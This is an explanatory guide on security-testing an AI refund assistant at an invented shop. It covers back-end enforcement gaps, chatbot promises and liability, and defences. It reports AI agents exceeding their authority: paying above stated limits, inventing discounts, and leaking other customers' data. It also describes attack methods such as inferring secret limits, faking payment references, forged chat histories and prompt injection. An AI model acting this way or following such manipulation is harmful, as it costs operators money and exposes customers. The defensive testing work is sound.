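Photographs have become weaker evidence for a refund. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) describes a British ceramics firm that received a picture of a smashed mug and suspected that AI had produced it. The founder said the fragments would not have made a whole mug. The firm got no reply when it asked for more pictures, but it has not proved the image false. Hannah Marriott, a marketing lecturer at Cardiff Business School, told the BBC that detection tools can be wrong and that the simplest remedy is to ask for the item back. If an assistant asks for a photo, the tester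 should find out whether a person or a program checks it before the shop pays the refund.

### Which rules the software checks

The wording of a policy rarely shows whether software enforces it. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) includes a conversation from the retail benchmark in which the back end enforced one rule but not another. A customer asked to return an office chair, and an agent called LoopTool submitted the return without waiting for the customer to confirm. The policy forbids that, but the back end accepted the call and changed the order's status to "return requested". When the customer decided to exchange the chair instead, the agent tried to make the exchange, but the back end rejected it because only a delivered order qualifies.

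The benchmark's back end therefore enforces the rule on order status but relies on the model to ask for confirmation. The agent also tried to cancel the return with a tool that did not exist, and got another error. A customer who saw only the chat might not have known which error came from a rule and which from a missing tool.

Sometimes an agent's instructions identify rules that the software does not check. The airline policy in *τ-bench* states that the cancellation tool does not check whether a booking qualifies. In a log from BitGN (2026), which runs an online arena for AI agents, the documents give conditions for refunds and add that the refund commands "do not enforce this policy for you".

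Such warnings may make the model more careful, but anyone who extracts the system prompt learns which rules only the model enforces. An operator who finds one in its own system prompt should treat it as a sign that a check is missing.

### Comparing the policy, the assistant and the back end

At Harrow Lane, the tester copies every refund rule from the returns page, then asks the assistant about each one in several fresh sessions. On the staging copy, the tester makes ordinary requests just below and just above each limit, then reads the payment records.

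In the last step, a staff member bypasses the model and sends refund calls directly to the staging copy's back end, because conversation alone is unlikely to reach the $200 limit. This step belongs in the second round because it requires the answer key.

The requests claim damage that never happened, which is another reason to keep them off the live site. Media Drum World notes that under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false claim made to get money can be fraud even if it is made to a machine. An authorised tester isn't being dishonest, but invented claims in the live records could mislead the shop's fraud staff.

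These are the invented results for Harrow Lane:

| Rule | Returns page | Assistant's answer | Assistant's behaviour on the staging copy | Back end when called directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per order | No figure | $75 | Paid $60; passed $90 to staff in 9 of 10 sessions and paid it in 1 | Accepts a refund of $200; rejects $201 |
| Amount per customer per month | No figure | $150 | Paid three refunds of $60 in separate chats | No limit |
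| Age of order | 30 days | 30 days | Refused a lamp delivered two months ago | Pays |
| Made-to-order goods | No refund | No refund | Refused a table | Pays |
| Store credit | Not mentioned | Available for damaged goods | Issued $90 | No limit |
| Evidence of damage | Not mentioned | A description | Paid without a photo | No check |

A blind tester would report a limit of $75. The assistant usually keeps to that limit, but the one payment of $90 shows that it can exceed it, and the shop's refund authority extends to $200 per refund. The gap between $75 and $200 would still exist if the assistant had passed all ten requests to staff.

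The missing monthly limit could cost more than the difference between $75 and $200. A customer with five eligible $200 orders should get no more than $150 in a month, but if the model wrongly approved a full refund for each order, the back end would issue $1,000. Testers should also request two refunds on the same order, because the $200 limit applies to each refund and might not stop the second.

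The store-credit result was not in the answer key, which lists three limits on refunds and none on credit. Nobody at the shop had decided how much credit the assistant could give. A blind tester could find this out by accepting credit when the assistant offered it instead of money.

### What a refusal reveals

When the assistant refuses to refund the two-month-old lamp, the customer learns that it can read delivery dates and applies a deadline. If it explains that refunds end after 30 days, the customer also learns the exact rule. Some refusals disclose more than the rule. Lin and colleagues tested a retail agent that declined to discuss another customer's order but revealed that customer's user ID and part of the address.

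A refusal does not show what would have happened if the assistant had agreed. The same polite refusal can appear in the chat whether the model followed its instructions, made up a rule, or called the refund tool and received an error.

The staging copy's log shows whether the model or software refused the refund. If there is no refund call, the model refused and the back end was never tested. If there is a call and an error, software rejected that particular request, though it might accept one for a different amount or order. At Harrow Lane, the log for the lamp has no refund call, and the direct test shows that the back end would have paid.

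A single $90 refund proves that the $75 limit is not enforced, but refusals leave the question open, however many there are. A tester who has seen only refusals should report how many there were and call the limit "stated" rather than "enforced", because only the direct test can justify the stronger term.

### How restrictions fail

The results let the shop sort its restrictions by what happens when the model makes a mistake.

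| Class | Example at Harrow Lane | What happens if the model makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No limit on store credit | The shop issues whatever amount the model chose |
| Stated but not enforced | $75 per order; $150 per month; no refund on made-to-order goods | The back end pays |
| Enforced in one channel only | No refund after 30 days | The back end pays, although the website's returns form would have rejected the request |
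| Enforced everywhere | $200 per refund; no address change after dispatch | The back end returns an error |

A missing restriction is easy to overlook because the assistant follows its instructions, the back end accepts a valid call, and no test of the existing rules fails. Going through the six parts for every tool that moves money is a better way to find these gaps than starting from the shop's list of rules.

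A rule enforced in only one channel can mislead even the shop's own staff about where it applies. Harrow Lane's developers built the 30-day check into the returns form years before the shop had an assistant. Someone who tests the form sees the deadline enforced and may assume it applies everywhere, but the refund tool bypasses the form when it calls the payment software. Testers should try the same request through every channel that can lead to a payment, including the cancellation and exchange tools.

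A restriction can also change class without anyone editing it. If Harrow Lane adds a second refund tool for its phone app and forgets to include the address or amount checks, a rule that was enforced everywhere will then be enforced in only one channel.

Some restrictions cannot move to the back end because they concern what the assistant writes, such as rules against mentioning a discount or describing the staff handbook. Refunds, address changes and orders require the model to call software, so the back end can check them.

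### Why a fixed limit cannot stay secret

Harrow Lane does not publish its $75 limit and could instruct the assistant never to mention it. Customers could still work it out from which requests the assistant pays and which it passes to staff. Each request for an amount at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range.

Suppose an outsider knows only that the limit is between $0 and $500 and wants to place it within a $5 interval. The range contains 100 such intervals. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough because they can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 cases, while six can distinguish only 64.

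If the limit is $75, the first answer rules out everything above $250 and the second rules out everything above $125. After the seventh answer, the limit must lie between about $74 and $78, and the only multiple of $5 in that range is $75. Raising the top of the original range to $1,000 would add one question.

The model's randomness makes this slower. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that to 82% but requires 21 questions. If the assistant won't answer hypothetical questions and responds only to requests about real orders, an outsider also needs suitable purchases, though several people can share what they learn.

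Vaguer wording doesn't hide the refund limit, because customers can still see whether they were paid or had to wait for a person. The shop could hide the limit by sending every request to staff, but then it would lose the benefit of automatic refunds. It could also vary the limit at random between, say, $50 and $100, but outsiders would still learn that requests under $50 always succeed.

The operator therefore has to choose a limit it can afford even if customers know it. Suppose Harrow Lane receives 1,000 requests a month for $75 or less and pays $4 for staff to check each one, or $4,000 in all. Dishonest customers who know the limit will claim the full $75, so 53 false claims would cost about as much as the checks. If the shop expects fewer than that, automatic payment is cheaper even when everyone knows the limit. With a limit of $200 and the same total cost of checking, it would break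 even at 20 false claims.

This calculation assumes that staff would catch every false claim, so it overstates the benefit of checking. It is also hard to estimate how many claims are false. Media Drum World cites research by Cifas and the University of Portsmouth in which one in 40 British consumers admitted to making a false refund claim. That is a share of consumers, not of refund requests, so the shop needs figures from its own orders.

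### Promises the assistant had no authority to make

An assistant can still promise a payment that a back-end limit would block. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot said that a customer could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the claim.

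Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The customer, Moffatt, won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate and Moffatt had relied on it. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a chatbot can bind a company to a new contract.

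In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that courts should hold companies to such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority. Apparent authority is what a business has led a reasonable customer to believe its agent may do, as distinct from actual authority, which is what the business has allowed the agent to do. Hinojosa writes that a chatbot with the company's branding and an official support role looks authorised, and a customer has no way of checking. She also argues that a standard disclaimer should not release the company, because the business chose to use the chatbot and is better placed to prevent mistakes.

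Her argument is strongest for a plausible statement about an ordinary policy, like the one Moffatt relied on, and weaker for her own opening example, a small British shop whose chatbot reportedly invented an 80% discount. That story comes from an anonymous Reddit post in February 2026, and neither her article nor the Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* independently confirms it.

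According to the post, a customer talked the chatbot into a 25% discount and then negotiated it up to 80%. The chatbot produced a code, and the customer placed an order worth more than £8,000. The shop's system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit and wrote the code in the order comments. When the owner cancelled the order, the customer threatened to go to small claims court.

If the account is accurate, the software enforced the restriction on discounts, but the shop still ended up in a dispute. The customer would have had to persuade a court that relying on an 80% discount was reasonable after spending an hour talking the chatbot into it. Hinojosa reports that the owner refunded the deposit, and neither account mentions a ruling.

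A chatbot's offer can also look reasonable and still be unauthorised. The Autopian, citing CBC, reports that a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto offered to buy back a customer's 2021 car for $27,162.79. When the customer asked for $28,000, the chatbot allegedly replied that this sounded reasonable. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the dealer withdrew the offer. The dealer later reinstated it, according to the headline of a forum post by ValueSubtracted, *BMW dealership reinstated the AI offer after hearing from CBC News*. Publicity seems to have settled the matter without a court, so the case is of little use for understanding the law.

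Later rulings have not clearly answered the question about promises. A commenter on ValueSubtracted's post describes a temporary injunction from the Regional Court of Munich that treated Google's AI-generated search summaries as the company's own content. If the description is right, the decision supports the view that a company is responsible for its AI's text. But the case concerned false claims about two publishers, and nobody had relied on a promised discount or refund.

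English courts do not have to follow the Canadian tribunal, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that they would reason similarly. They would probably ask whether the information was accurate, whether the business took reasonable care and whether the customer could reasonably rely on the answer. It is still unclear which disclaimers would work, how often a company must test its chatbot, and who is liable when an outside vendor supplies it.

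A tester should record any promise that goes beyond the shop's policy, even if the back end refuses to carry it out. The record should include the chatbot's exact wording and how much persuasion the promise took, because an offer made after one plain question is easier to rely on than one made after an hour of pressure.

The same record should include wrong refusals. British buyers can usually reject faulty goods for a full refund within 30 days, and for six months the seller must repair or replace them unless it can prove that they were sound when sold. If Harrow Lane sold to Britain, its assistant could properly refer a $120 claim for a faulty rug to staff. But it would mislead customers if it said that $75 was the most the shop would pay, or that they had no rights if a lamp failed after two months.

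The law firm Cooley (2026) advises companies not to assume that a vendor's AI agent complies with consumer law, and to test it extensively before launching any change. For Harrow Lane, that means repeating the questions about refunds and discounts after each change to the model or system prompt, even if the back-end limits stay the same.

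## Judging which findings enlarge the attack surface

Harrow Lane's testing produces a list that mixes serious faults with trivia. The assistant will recite its rule on late returns, it can email transcripts, and the back end will pay $200 although the system prompt says $75. An attack surface is all the ways an outsider could do harm through a system. A tool becomes part of it as soon as the shop connects it, whether or not anyone outside has noticed. The shop should therefore rate each finding by the action behind it, regardless of how hard it was to discover.

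### Four questions about each finding

1. **What action does it concern?** Reading a help article, looking up an order, sending an email and paying out money carry very different risks.
2. **Does the back end check the action independently?** A check counts only if software reaches its own answer from the company's records. It is not enough to confirm that the model supplied an order number in the right format.
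3. **Can outsiders reach it?** Some actions are open to anyone with a browser, some only to a customer with a suitable order, and some only to staff.
4. **What does one misuse cost?** The answer may be a sum of money, another customer's data or an hour of staff time. The shop should also note whether anything would stop a second misuse.

A finding rates low if the back end checks the action completely or if no outsider can reach it. Otherwise, the rating depends on how much harm one misuse could do. Harrow Lane might rate a finding high if one misuse could expose another customer's data, or if its cost could reach $100 or has no upper limit, and medium if it would cost less. A larger retailer would set a different threshold. If nobody knows the answer to a question, the shop should assume the worst plausible answer until someone checks.

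The method doesn't account for how often the model refuses. On the staging copy, the assistant paid a $90 refund in one session out of ten. At that rate, a customer who kept trying in fresh chats would probably get a refund before long. Ten sessions are too few to measure the rate well, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%.

### Five findings at Harrow Lane

| Finding | Action | Independent check | Who can reach it | Cost of one misuse | Rating |
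|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit has no limit | Issues credit | None | Any customer who reports damage | No upper bound | High |
| The back end accepts refunds of $200, but the stated limit is $75 | Pays money | Only above $200 | A customer with an eligible order over $75 | Up to $125 more than the shop intended | High |
| The assistant emails transcripts | Sends email from the shop's address | None; the tool accepts any recipient | Anyone | A misleading email in the shop's name | Medium |
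| The assistant quotes the staff handbook | Reads an internal document | None | Anyone | Up to $40 in undeserved goodwill | Medium |
| Customers ask for address changes after dispatch | Changes an order | Complete | Any customer | Nothing, because the change fails | Low |

Store credit ranks first, although it was missing from the answer key, because nothing in the software would stop the model from issuing $3,000 of it. Credit does cost the shop less than its face value, since customers spend it on goods the shop bought at wholesale prices. If those goods cost half their selling price, $300 of credit costs the shop $150.

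The cost of the refund gap is easier to estimate. A dishonest customer could already claim $75 within the stated limit, so the gap adds at most $125 to each false claim. Without an enforced monthly limit, the customer could also repeat the claim.

In this invented example, the handbook lets staff offer up to $40 to settle a complaint, and someone who has read the criteria could write a complaint that meets them. The loss is small, but the shop can't undo the disclosure, whereas it can lower a refund limit in minutes.

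The back-end check keeps the address-change tool's rating low, even though redirecting a parcel is a familiar kind of fraud. Changes before dispatch need a separate rating.

### A booking service with no payment check

A weak answer to the second question can make the other three much worse. Akamai security researcher Amit (2026) illustrates this in *From Recon to Free Flights* with Varda, a fictional travel agent that can search for flights, take payments and issue tickets.

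Varda's system prompt forbids it to confirm a booking without a successful payment. In the example, an outsider learns this rule and what a payment record looks like, then convinces the model that the payment has gone through. The model passes a payment reference to the booking service, which accepts it because it has the right format. The service doesn't check for a matching payment, so the outsider gets a $602 ticket without paying.

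Reconnaissance made the deception possible, but the deception would have failed if the booking service had looked up the payment itself and confirmed that it existed, covered the right amount and belonged to this booking. Amit recommends that the service verify the reference against the payments database.

Amit designed this demonstration to succeed, so it can't show how many real booking services have this fault. Harrow Lane's refund software checks whether the customer paid for an order, so a false claim about payment in the chat would not get past it. But the software can't check facts such as whether a lamp is cracked, so for those the shop has to rely on the customer's word, a photograph or the returned item.

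Amit also points out that an attacker with a list of tools considers which ones could be used together. Harrow Lane's eight tools form 28 pairs, few enough to examine one by one. For example, a customer might receive $48 in store credit for a broken lamp and then a $48 refund for the same lamp, unless the back end checks refunds against store credits.

### An edit permission that covered the price

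Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes another demonstration, this time with working software. Researchers at Tenable, a cybersecurity company, built an AI travel agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a no-code tool for creating AI agents. They gave it invented customer data and card numbers.

The agent could edit bookings so that customers could change their travel dates or number of guests. The same permission let it change the price, and the researchers got it to cut a trip from $1,000 to $0. The agent had declined to list its actions when first asked, but described them all after the researchers reworded the request.

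The agent also had a lookup action that the researchers had chosen because it returned one booking at a time. The agent ran it several times in one reply and disclosed other customers' invented card details. According to Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data*, the agent's instructions told it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing information or making changes. Its permissions were much wider than this stated restriction implied.

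Tenable's account supports a narrower conclusion than Ynetnews's claim of a critical vulnerability in Microsoft's platform, because the decisive fault was a permission the researchers had given their own agent. Other builders could easily make the same mistake, but the test does not measure how many have. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems.

A tool's name may be a poor guide to what it can change. A tester who finds Harrow Lane's address-change tool should find out which fields of the order record it can write to. If it can also alter the price or the customer's email address, the finding needs a higher rating than the tool's name suggests.

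### An email feature on live support bots

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), published by Intigriti, which runs bug-bounty programmes, reports findings from real support systems and summarises a talk that De Ceukelaire gave at DEF CON 34. The research earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends. The article does not identify the companies or the examples that earned money, and some examples use placeholder addresses, so it is unclear how many the researchers carried out on live systems.

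Many support bots can email a customer a transcript of the chat. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would consider misuse of this feature worth knowing about but not urgent. The misuse becomes serious when the same bot also accepts requests by email, can act on customer accounts and fails to verify who sent a message. A stranger may then be able to read a customer's details or have the bot change the account.

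Harrow Lane's transcript tool rates medium because customers can reach the assistant only through the chat window. If the shop later let people continue a conversation by email, misidentifying a sender could give strangers access to the order lookup and the refund tool. The rating should then rise to high, even though the transcript tool had not changed.

The same research raises doubts about human approval. In one example, a false record of an earlier approval leads to a refund of $4,200. Staff who rely on the conversation can be misled by the same text that misleads the model. Their approval is an independent check only if they look up the order and any earlier approval in the company's own records.

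A bounty is better evidence that a fault matters than a demonstration is, because the company examined its own system and decided to pay. Bounties don't show how common the fault is, because researchers publish their successes and rarely count the bots on which their attacks failed.

### How much knowledge helps an attacker

In all three cases an outsider learned something and then misused a tool, but the cases don't show how much the knowledge contributed to the misuse. Researchers have tried to measure this in a few experiments by comparing attackers who knew more with attackers who knew less.

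The study closest to a refund assistant is *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025). It tests an automated attacker, CRAFT, against the simulated customer-service agents of *τ-bench*. CRAFT has the agent's complete policy. One part works out which rules matter for the request, and others plan and hold the conversation. The researchers also removed the policy analysis and measured the difference.

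*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of attack, in which the agent's user is honest and the attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The researchers compared planted text that used the correct names of the user and the model, wrong names, or no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with banking tasks in which the attacker wanted personal data.

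Two further studies cover settings less like a support chat. *ToolTweak* (2025) concerns tool providers who word their descriptions so that AI agents will choose their tools over a competitor's. *VeriGrey* (2026) compares black-box testing with grey-box testing, in which the tester has some information from inside the agent.

| Study | What the better-informed attacker had | Success with less | Success with more | Ratio |
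|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Names of the user and the model | 45.8% | 47.7% | 1.04 |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Names of the user and the model | 12.7% | 16.8% | 1.32 |
| Nakash and colleagues, airline agent | An analysis of the policy | 55.0% | 70.0% | 1.27 |
| *ToolTweak* | Details of rival tools and users' requests | About 60% | Over 80% | About 1.3 |
| *VeriGrey*, with GPT-4.1 | Information from inside the agent | – | – | Almost 2 |

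The gain in the first row could easily be chance, since AgentDojo has 629 test cases, which gives a measured success rate a margin of error of about four percentage points. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the system or the victim helps only marginally. The other gains are larger, but none does much more than double the attacker's success rate.

Against the airline agent, an attacker needs an average of 1.4 conversations per success at a 70% success rate and 1.8 at 55%, a difference of less than half a conversation. A plain simulated user without CRAFT's planning succeeded 42.5% of the time, or once in 2.4 conversations. These averages assume that every conversation has the same chance of success, but some requests probably succeed nearly every time and others never do. The experiment also removed a planning step, which isn't quite the same as hiding the policy. It used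 GPT-4o, and success rates against the retail agent were far lower.

Wrong information can make an attack less likely to work. In AgentDojo, using the wrong name for the user or the model cut the success rate from 45.8% to about 23%, but in the banking tests a wrong name lowered it only from 12.7% to 11.1%. The large drop may therefore have depended on the particular tasks. If it were general, the false answers that assistants give about themselves would offer some accidental protection.

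Both sets of figures are now mainly of historical interest. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested the type of message that had worked best in AgentDojo on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it succeeded in at most 5% of cases. Attacks written for each scenario did slightly better, at 2.1% to 5.6%. For GPT-5-mini, the success rate rose fivefold, but only from 0.4% to 2.1%. Tailoring an attack may therefore make a larger proportional difference against a model that resists generic ones.

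The choice of model and surrounding software can matter far more than what an outsider learns. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested customer-service agents in configurations that were about equally good at ordinary tasks. When the user was the attacker, the attack success rate ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code to 70.2% for GPT-5.2 with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Financial fraud was among the categories in which these direct attacks succeeded most often.

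Attackers can also succeed with very little information. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone who sees only an agent's inputs and outputs can carry out prompt injection and misuse tools. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) test this in *TACT-Bench* on a simulated retail agent with 33 tools. Their attacker never sees the policy, the system prompt or the tool list, and adapts its requests to the agent's replies.

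This attacker raised the failure rate by an average of 17.53% across six models, compared with four earlier attack methods. Hashemi Rad and colleagues count a conversation as a failure if the agent did something forbidden, or if it resisted the attack but then failed to complete a legitimate request from the same user. Even so, keeping the policy hidden did not protect these agents from a persistent user.

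### The dispute over secrecy

Security specialists disagree about whether an operator should try to hide any of this. OWASP holds that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. Nakash and colleagues also reject "security through obscurity", or relying on an attacker's ignorance, so they give their attacker the full policy.

Keeping the prompt secret is unreliable protection. Serpa and colleagues eventually extracted a planted code from 82% of the models they tried, and anyone can work out a fixed refund limit by watching which requests succeed. An operator who believes the prompt is hidden may also feel less need to add a separate check. Secrecy also wastes honest customers' time when the assistant won't tell them what it can do.

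Amit, by contrast, describes the system prompt as a map that shows an attacker which rules to satisfy, imitate or get around. He compares a generic attack to typing random database commands into a web form, which rarely works. An attacker who knows the rules and tools can write a request that looks normal. If he is right, each fact an assistant withholds slows fraud, and the extra questions an attacker has to ask may give the operator a chance to notice. Akamai has a commercial interest in this view because it sells a filter.

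Like OWASP, Amit writes that a sound application does not rely on the model to keep secrets or enforce payment rules, and OWASP does not ask anyone to publish a system prompt. They differ on how much effort an operator should put into limiting disclosure once the back-end checks are in place.

For Harrow Lane, whether a finding enlarges the attack surface depends on whether software can check the action. If the back end enforced the $75 limit, knowing the figure would not help an outsider get more than $75. But no database can confirm that a lamp is cracked, so knowing which descriptions of damage the assistant accepts without a photo does help a fraudster. The shop has a reason to keep those details out of the assistant's answers, although a patient customer could discover some of them by making claims.

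The present evidence favors OWASP's side for anything the back end can enforce. Knowledge of the system improved the attacker's chances by a modest factor in most of the experiments, while a complete back-end check reduces them to zero. The evidence is thinner for decisions that depend on the customer's word, because none of these studies tested them separately.

### What evidence would decide between them

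An experiment on a staging copy could measure both effects. Half of the attackers would receive the system prompt and the tool list, and the other half would receive neither. Within each half, some would face a back end that enforces every limit and others one that relies on the model to enforce them. The researchers would record how much money each attacker obtained through false claims and how many conversations it took.

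If OWASP is right, the informed attackers should gain little once the back end enforces the limits. If Amit's concern is justified, they should still get clearly more per conversation than uninformed ones, mostly through claims that no software can verify. A group of honest customers should also use the assistant with and without restrictions on what it discloses, because a small drop in fraud might not justify a large rise in unresolved complaints.

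Such a test would need more conversations than most teams run. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 160 conversations per group. If the model resists most attacks, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 per group. Automated attackers could run that many, but they may not behave like people who want the money.

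Records from real shops would help with that last problem. When a company's system prompt becomes public, its fraud team could compare false refund claims from the weeks before and after, and check whether the new claims use details that appeared only in the prompt. If false claims rose at companies that rely on the model's instructions but not at companies whose back ends enforce the same limits, that would favour OWASP's view. If they rose at both, that would mean disclosure does harm even where the checks are sound.

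## Reducing what is disclosed and noticing when someone is probing

OWASP and Amit both want back-end checks, so Harrow Lane can start with those without settling the dispute over secrecy. It should limit what the assistant can do before restricting what outsiders can learn.

### Repairs that limit what the assistant can do

Amit advises operators to treat every argument the model passes to a tool as untrusted input. Before Harrow Lane's back end pays a refund, it should check four things for itself:

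- **Identity.** An order number and an email address are weak proof, since anyone who has seen the confirmation email knows both. The chat has no login, so the shop can send a one-time code to the address on the order. The server then attaches the verified customer to each tool call, and the model can't substitute another.
- **Order.** The software applies the 30-day window and the rule on made-to-order goods, using the order record.
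- **Payment.** It confirms that the customer paid, and subtracts any refund or store credit already given for the same order.
- **Amount.** It pays automatically only if refunds and credit together stay within $75 for the order and $150 for the customer that month. It must record each payment before considering the next, or two chats running at once could both use the same allowance.

Checks like these let software enforce six of the nine restrictions in the answer key. The other three cover discount codes, reports of injury and revealing the instructions, and only the model can enforce them.

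The next step is to narrow the chatbot's permissions. In a June 2026 post on attacks through agents' tools, Microsoft recommends enabling only the tools an agent needs. It also recommends limiting the agent's autonomy ("least agency"), because an agent with few permissions can still do harm if it acts too autonomously. At Harrow Lane, the transcript tool should take the recipient from the order record and have no field where the model can enter an address. The address-change tool should be able to change only the address, and retrieval should not search the staff handbook.

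Refunds between $75 and $200 can wait for a person to approve them. Microsoft and Amit both recommend human approval for high-impact actions, and Amit wants it to happen outside the agent's own logic. The request should therefore appear in the staff's order system, alongside the customer's refund history. The threshold for human approval should not be too low, because people who approve hundreds of routine refunds a day may stop reading them.

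| Finding | Repair | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit has no limit | Credit counts towards the $75 and $150 limits | High | Low |
| The back end pays $200 | It pays more than $75 only with approval | High | Low |
| Transcripts go to any address | The tool uses the address on the order | Medium | Low |
| The assistant quotes the staff handbook | Retrieval no longer searches it | Medium | Low |
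| Customers ask for address changes after dispatch | None needed | Low | Low |

The customer with five eligible $200 orders could previously have received $1,000 in a month, but can now get at most $150 without approval. A customer can still lie about a cracked lamp and receive up to $75. That risk is medium, and the shop accepts it by paying small claims automatically.

### Repairs that limit what outsiders can learn

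The remaining repairs change none of these ratings. They make reconnaissance slower and some attacks less likely to work.

**Keeping the conversation history on the server prevents outsiders from forging it.** Kaya and colleagues found that forged histories made chatbots three to eight times as likely to do something unintended. Nine of the 17 plugins they studied avoid this by keeping the history on a server, with the model provider or within an open connection. If the browser has to hold the history, the server can sign each message and reject any altered history.

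Harrow Lane should also ask its vendor how retrieved text reaches the model. Seven of the plugins inserted it as a system message, which gives a stranger's product review the same authority as the shop's instructions. Labelling it as tool output would give it the lowest authority. Most of the plugins left retrieved text out of the site owner's logs, so the owner could not trace a strange answer to the review that caused it.

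**Send the browser only what the customer will see.** The server can remove tool names, arguments and raw results before it sends a reply.

Refund limits and other secrets are best kept out of the system prompt, since an outsider may be able to extract it. Once the back end enforces the limits, the model no longer needs the figures. The prompt can instead describe the process, in which the refund tool approves or rejects refunds and some requests go to staff.

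When a request fails, the back end can give the model a short reason, such as "outside the return period" or "needs review", and keep the details in a log. It should return the same error for an order that doesn't exist and for one that belongs to someone else, so that an outsider can't find out which order numbers are real.

### What to tell customers

| Subject | What the assistant should say | Reason |
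|---|---|---|
| Being an AI | So before the first exchange, and again whenever someone asks | EU law requires it |
| What it can do | It can look up orders, create return labels and refund small amounts | Customers need it to choose between chat and phone |
| The refund policy | The 30-day window, the exceptions and any legal rights beyond them | Customers need it, and consumer law forbids misleading them |
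| Reaching a person | How to do it and when staff are available | Customers need it |
| The $75 limit | Staff review larger refunds | The figure adds little for an honest customer |
| Tool names, parameters and error codes | Nothing | Customers have no use for them |
| Fraud checks and alert thresholds | Nothing | They mainly help people who want to avoid them |

The first row follows from Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list customer-support chatbots among the systems covered. The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly and cites helpdesk chatbots as an example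 of systems that do not qualify.

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough to tell customers that the chatbot is an AI, but the Commission expects that riskier contexts, including complaints handling, will need reminders. Calling it an "assistant" is not enough, and neither is a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is. Conversations about refunds often turn into complaints, so Harrow Lane would be safest with a label that stays visible throughout the chat.

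The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops or commissions a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A shop that commissions its own chatbot is therefore likely to be a provider, while one that rents a vendor's product unchanged may not be. Providers based outside the EU are also covered if people in the EU use the system's output, unless that use is incidental or unforeseen. The contract with the vendor should specify who displays the notice.

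The guidelines are not binding, according to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), but fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to do so.

Article 50 does not require a shop to disclose its tools or refund limits. EU consumer law separately forbids misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service.

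A shop could go further and have the assistant refuse every question about itself, but this costs money too. Suppose 2,000 customers a month ask whether the chat can handle a refund, 30% of them contact staff when they get no answer, and each contact costs $4. With these invented figures, refusing to answer costs $2,400 a month, so it would have to prevent 32 false claims of $75 a month to break even. It probably wouldn't prevent that many, because a fraudster can request a refund and see what happens. The estimate also leaves out customers who give up and shop elsewhere.

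Harrow Lane can instead write a short description of what the assistant does and have the assistant repeat it when asked. This should also make the assistant less likely to claim abilities it doesn't have, such as booking a courier. If a customer asks about something the shop keeps private, the assistant should decline to discuss it without denying that it exists.

### Why probing is hard to detect

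Honest customers and fraudsters can ask about refunds in the same words, so a guardrail that reads one message at a time can't tell them apart. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) observe in *PsychoPass* that attacks in general unfold over a conversation, while guardrails judge single messages.

Probing is also rare. Suppose the shop has 100,000 conversations in a month and 50 of them are probes. The detection rates here are invented:

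| Detector | Probes it catches | Ordinary chats it flags | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message filter | 90% | 2% | 45 | 1,999 | 2% |
| Rule for whole sessions | 60% | 0.05% | 30 | 50 | 38% |

The message filter catches 15 more probes than the session rule, but at five minutes per alarm, staff would spend about 170 hours a month checking its alarms, compared with less than seven hours for the session rule. When probes are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the share of probes caught.

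### Measured detection rates

Published tests of conversation-level detectors give very different results. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) begins with a flaw in the obvious method of scoring each message for suspicious phrases and averaging the scores. Four messages in a row that each score 0.5 have the same average as one such message, so if the alarm threshold is 0.7, a user can keep sending them without triggering it.

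Corll instead takes the highest message score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that contain a suspicious phrase. The four messages then score 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, which triggers the alarm. The method also adds points when a conversation mixes several kinds of suspicious phrase, escalates steadily or keeps repeating a request. On 10,654 conversations, it caught 90.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.20% of harmless conversations.

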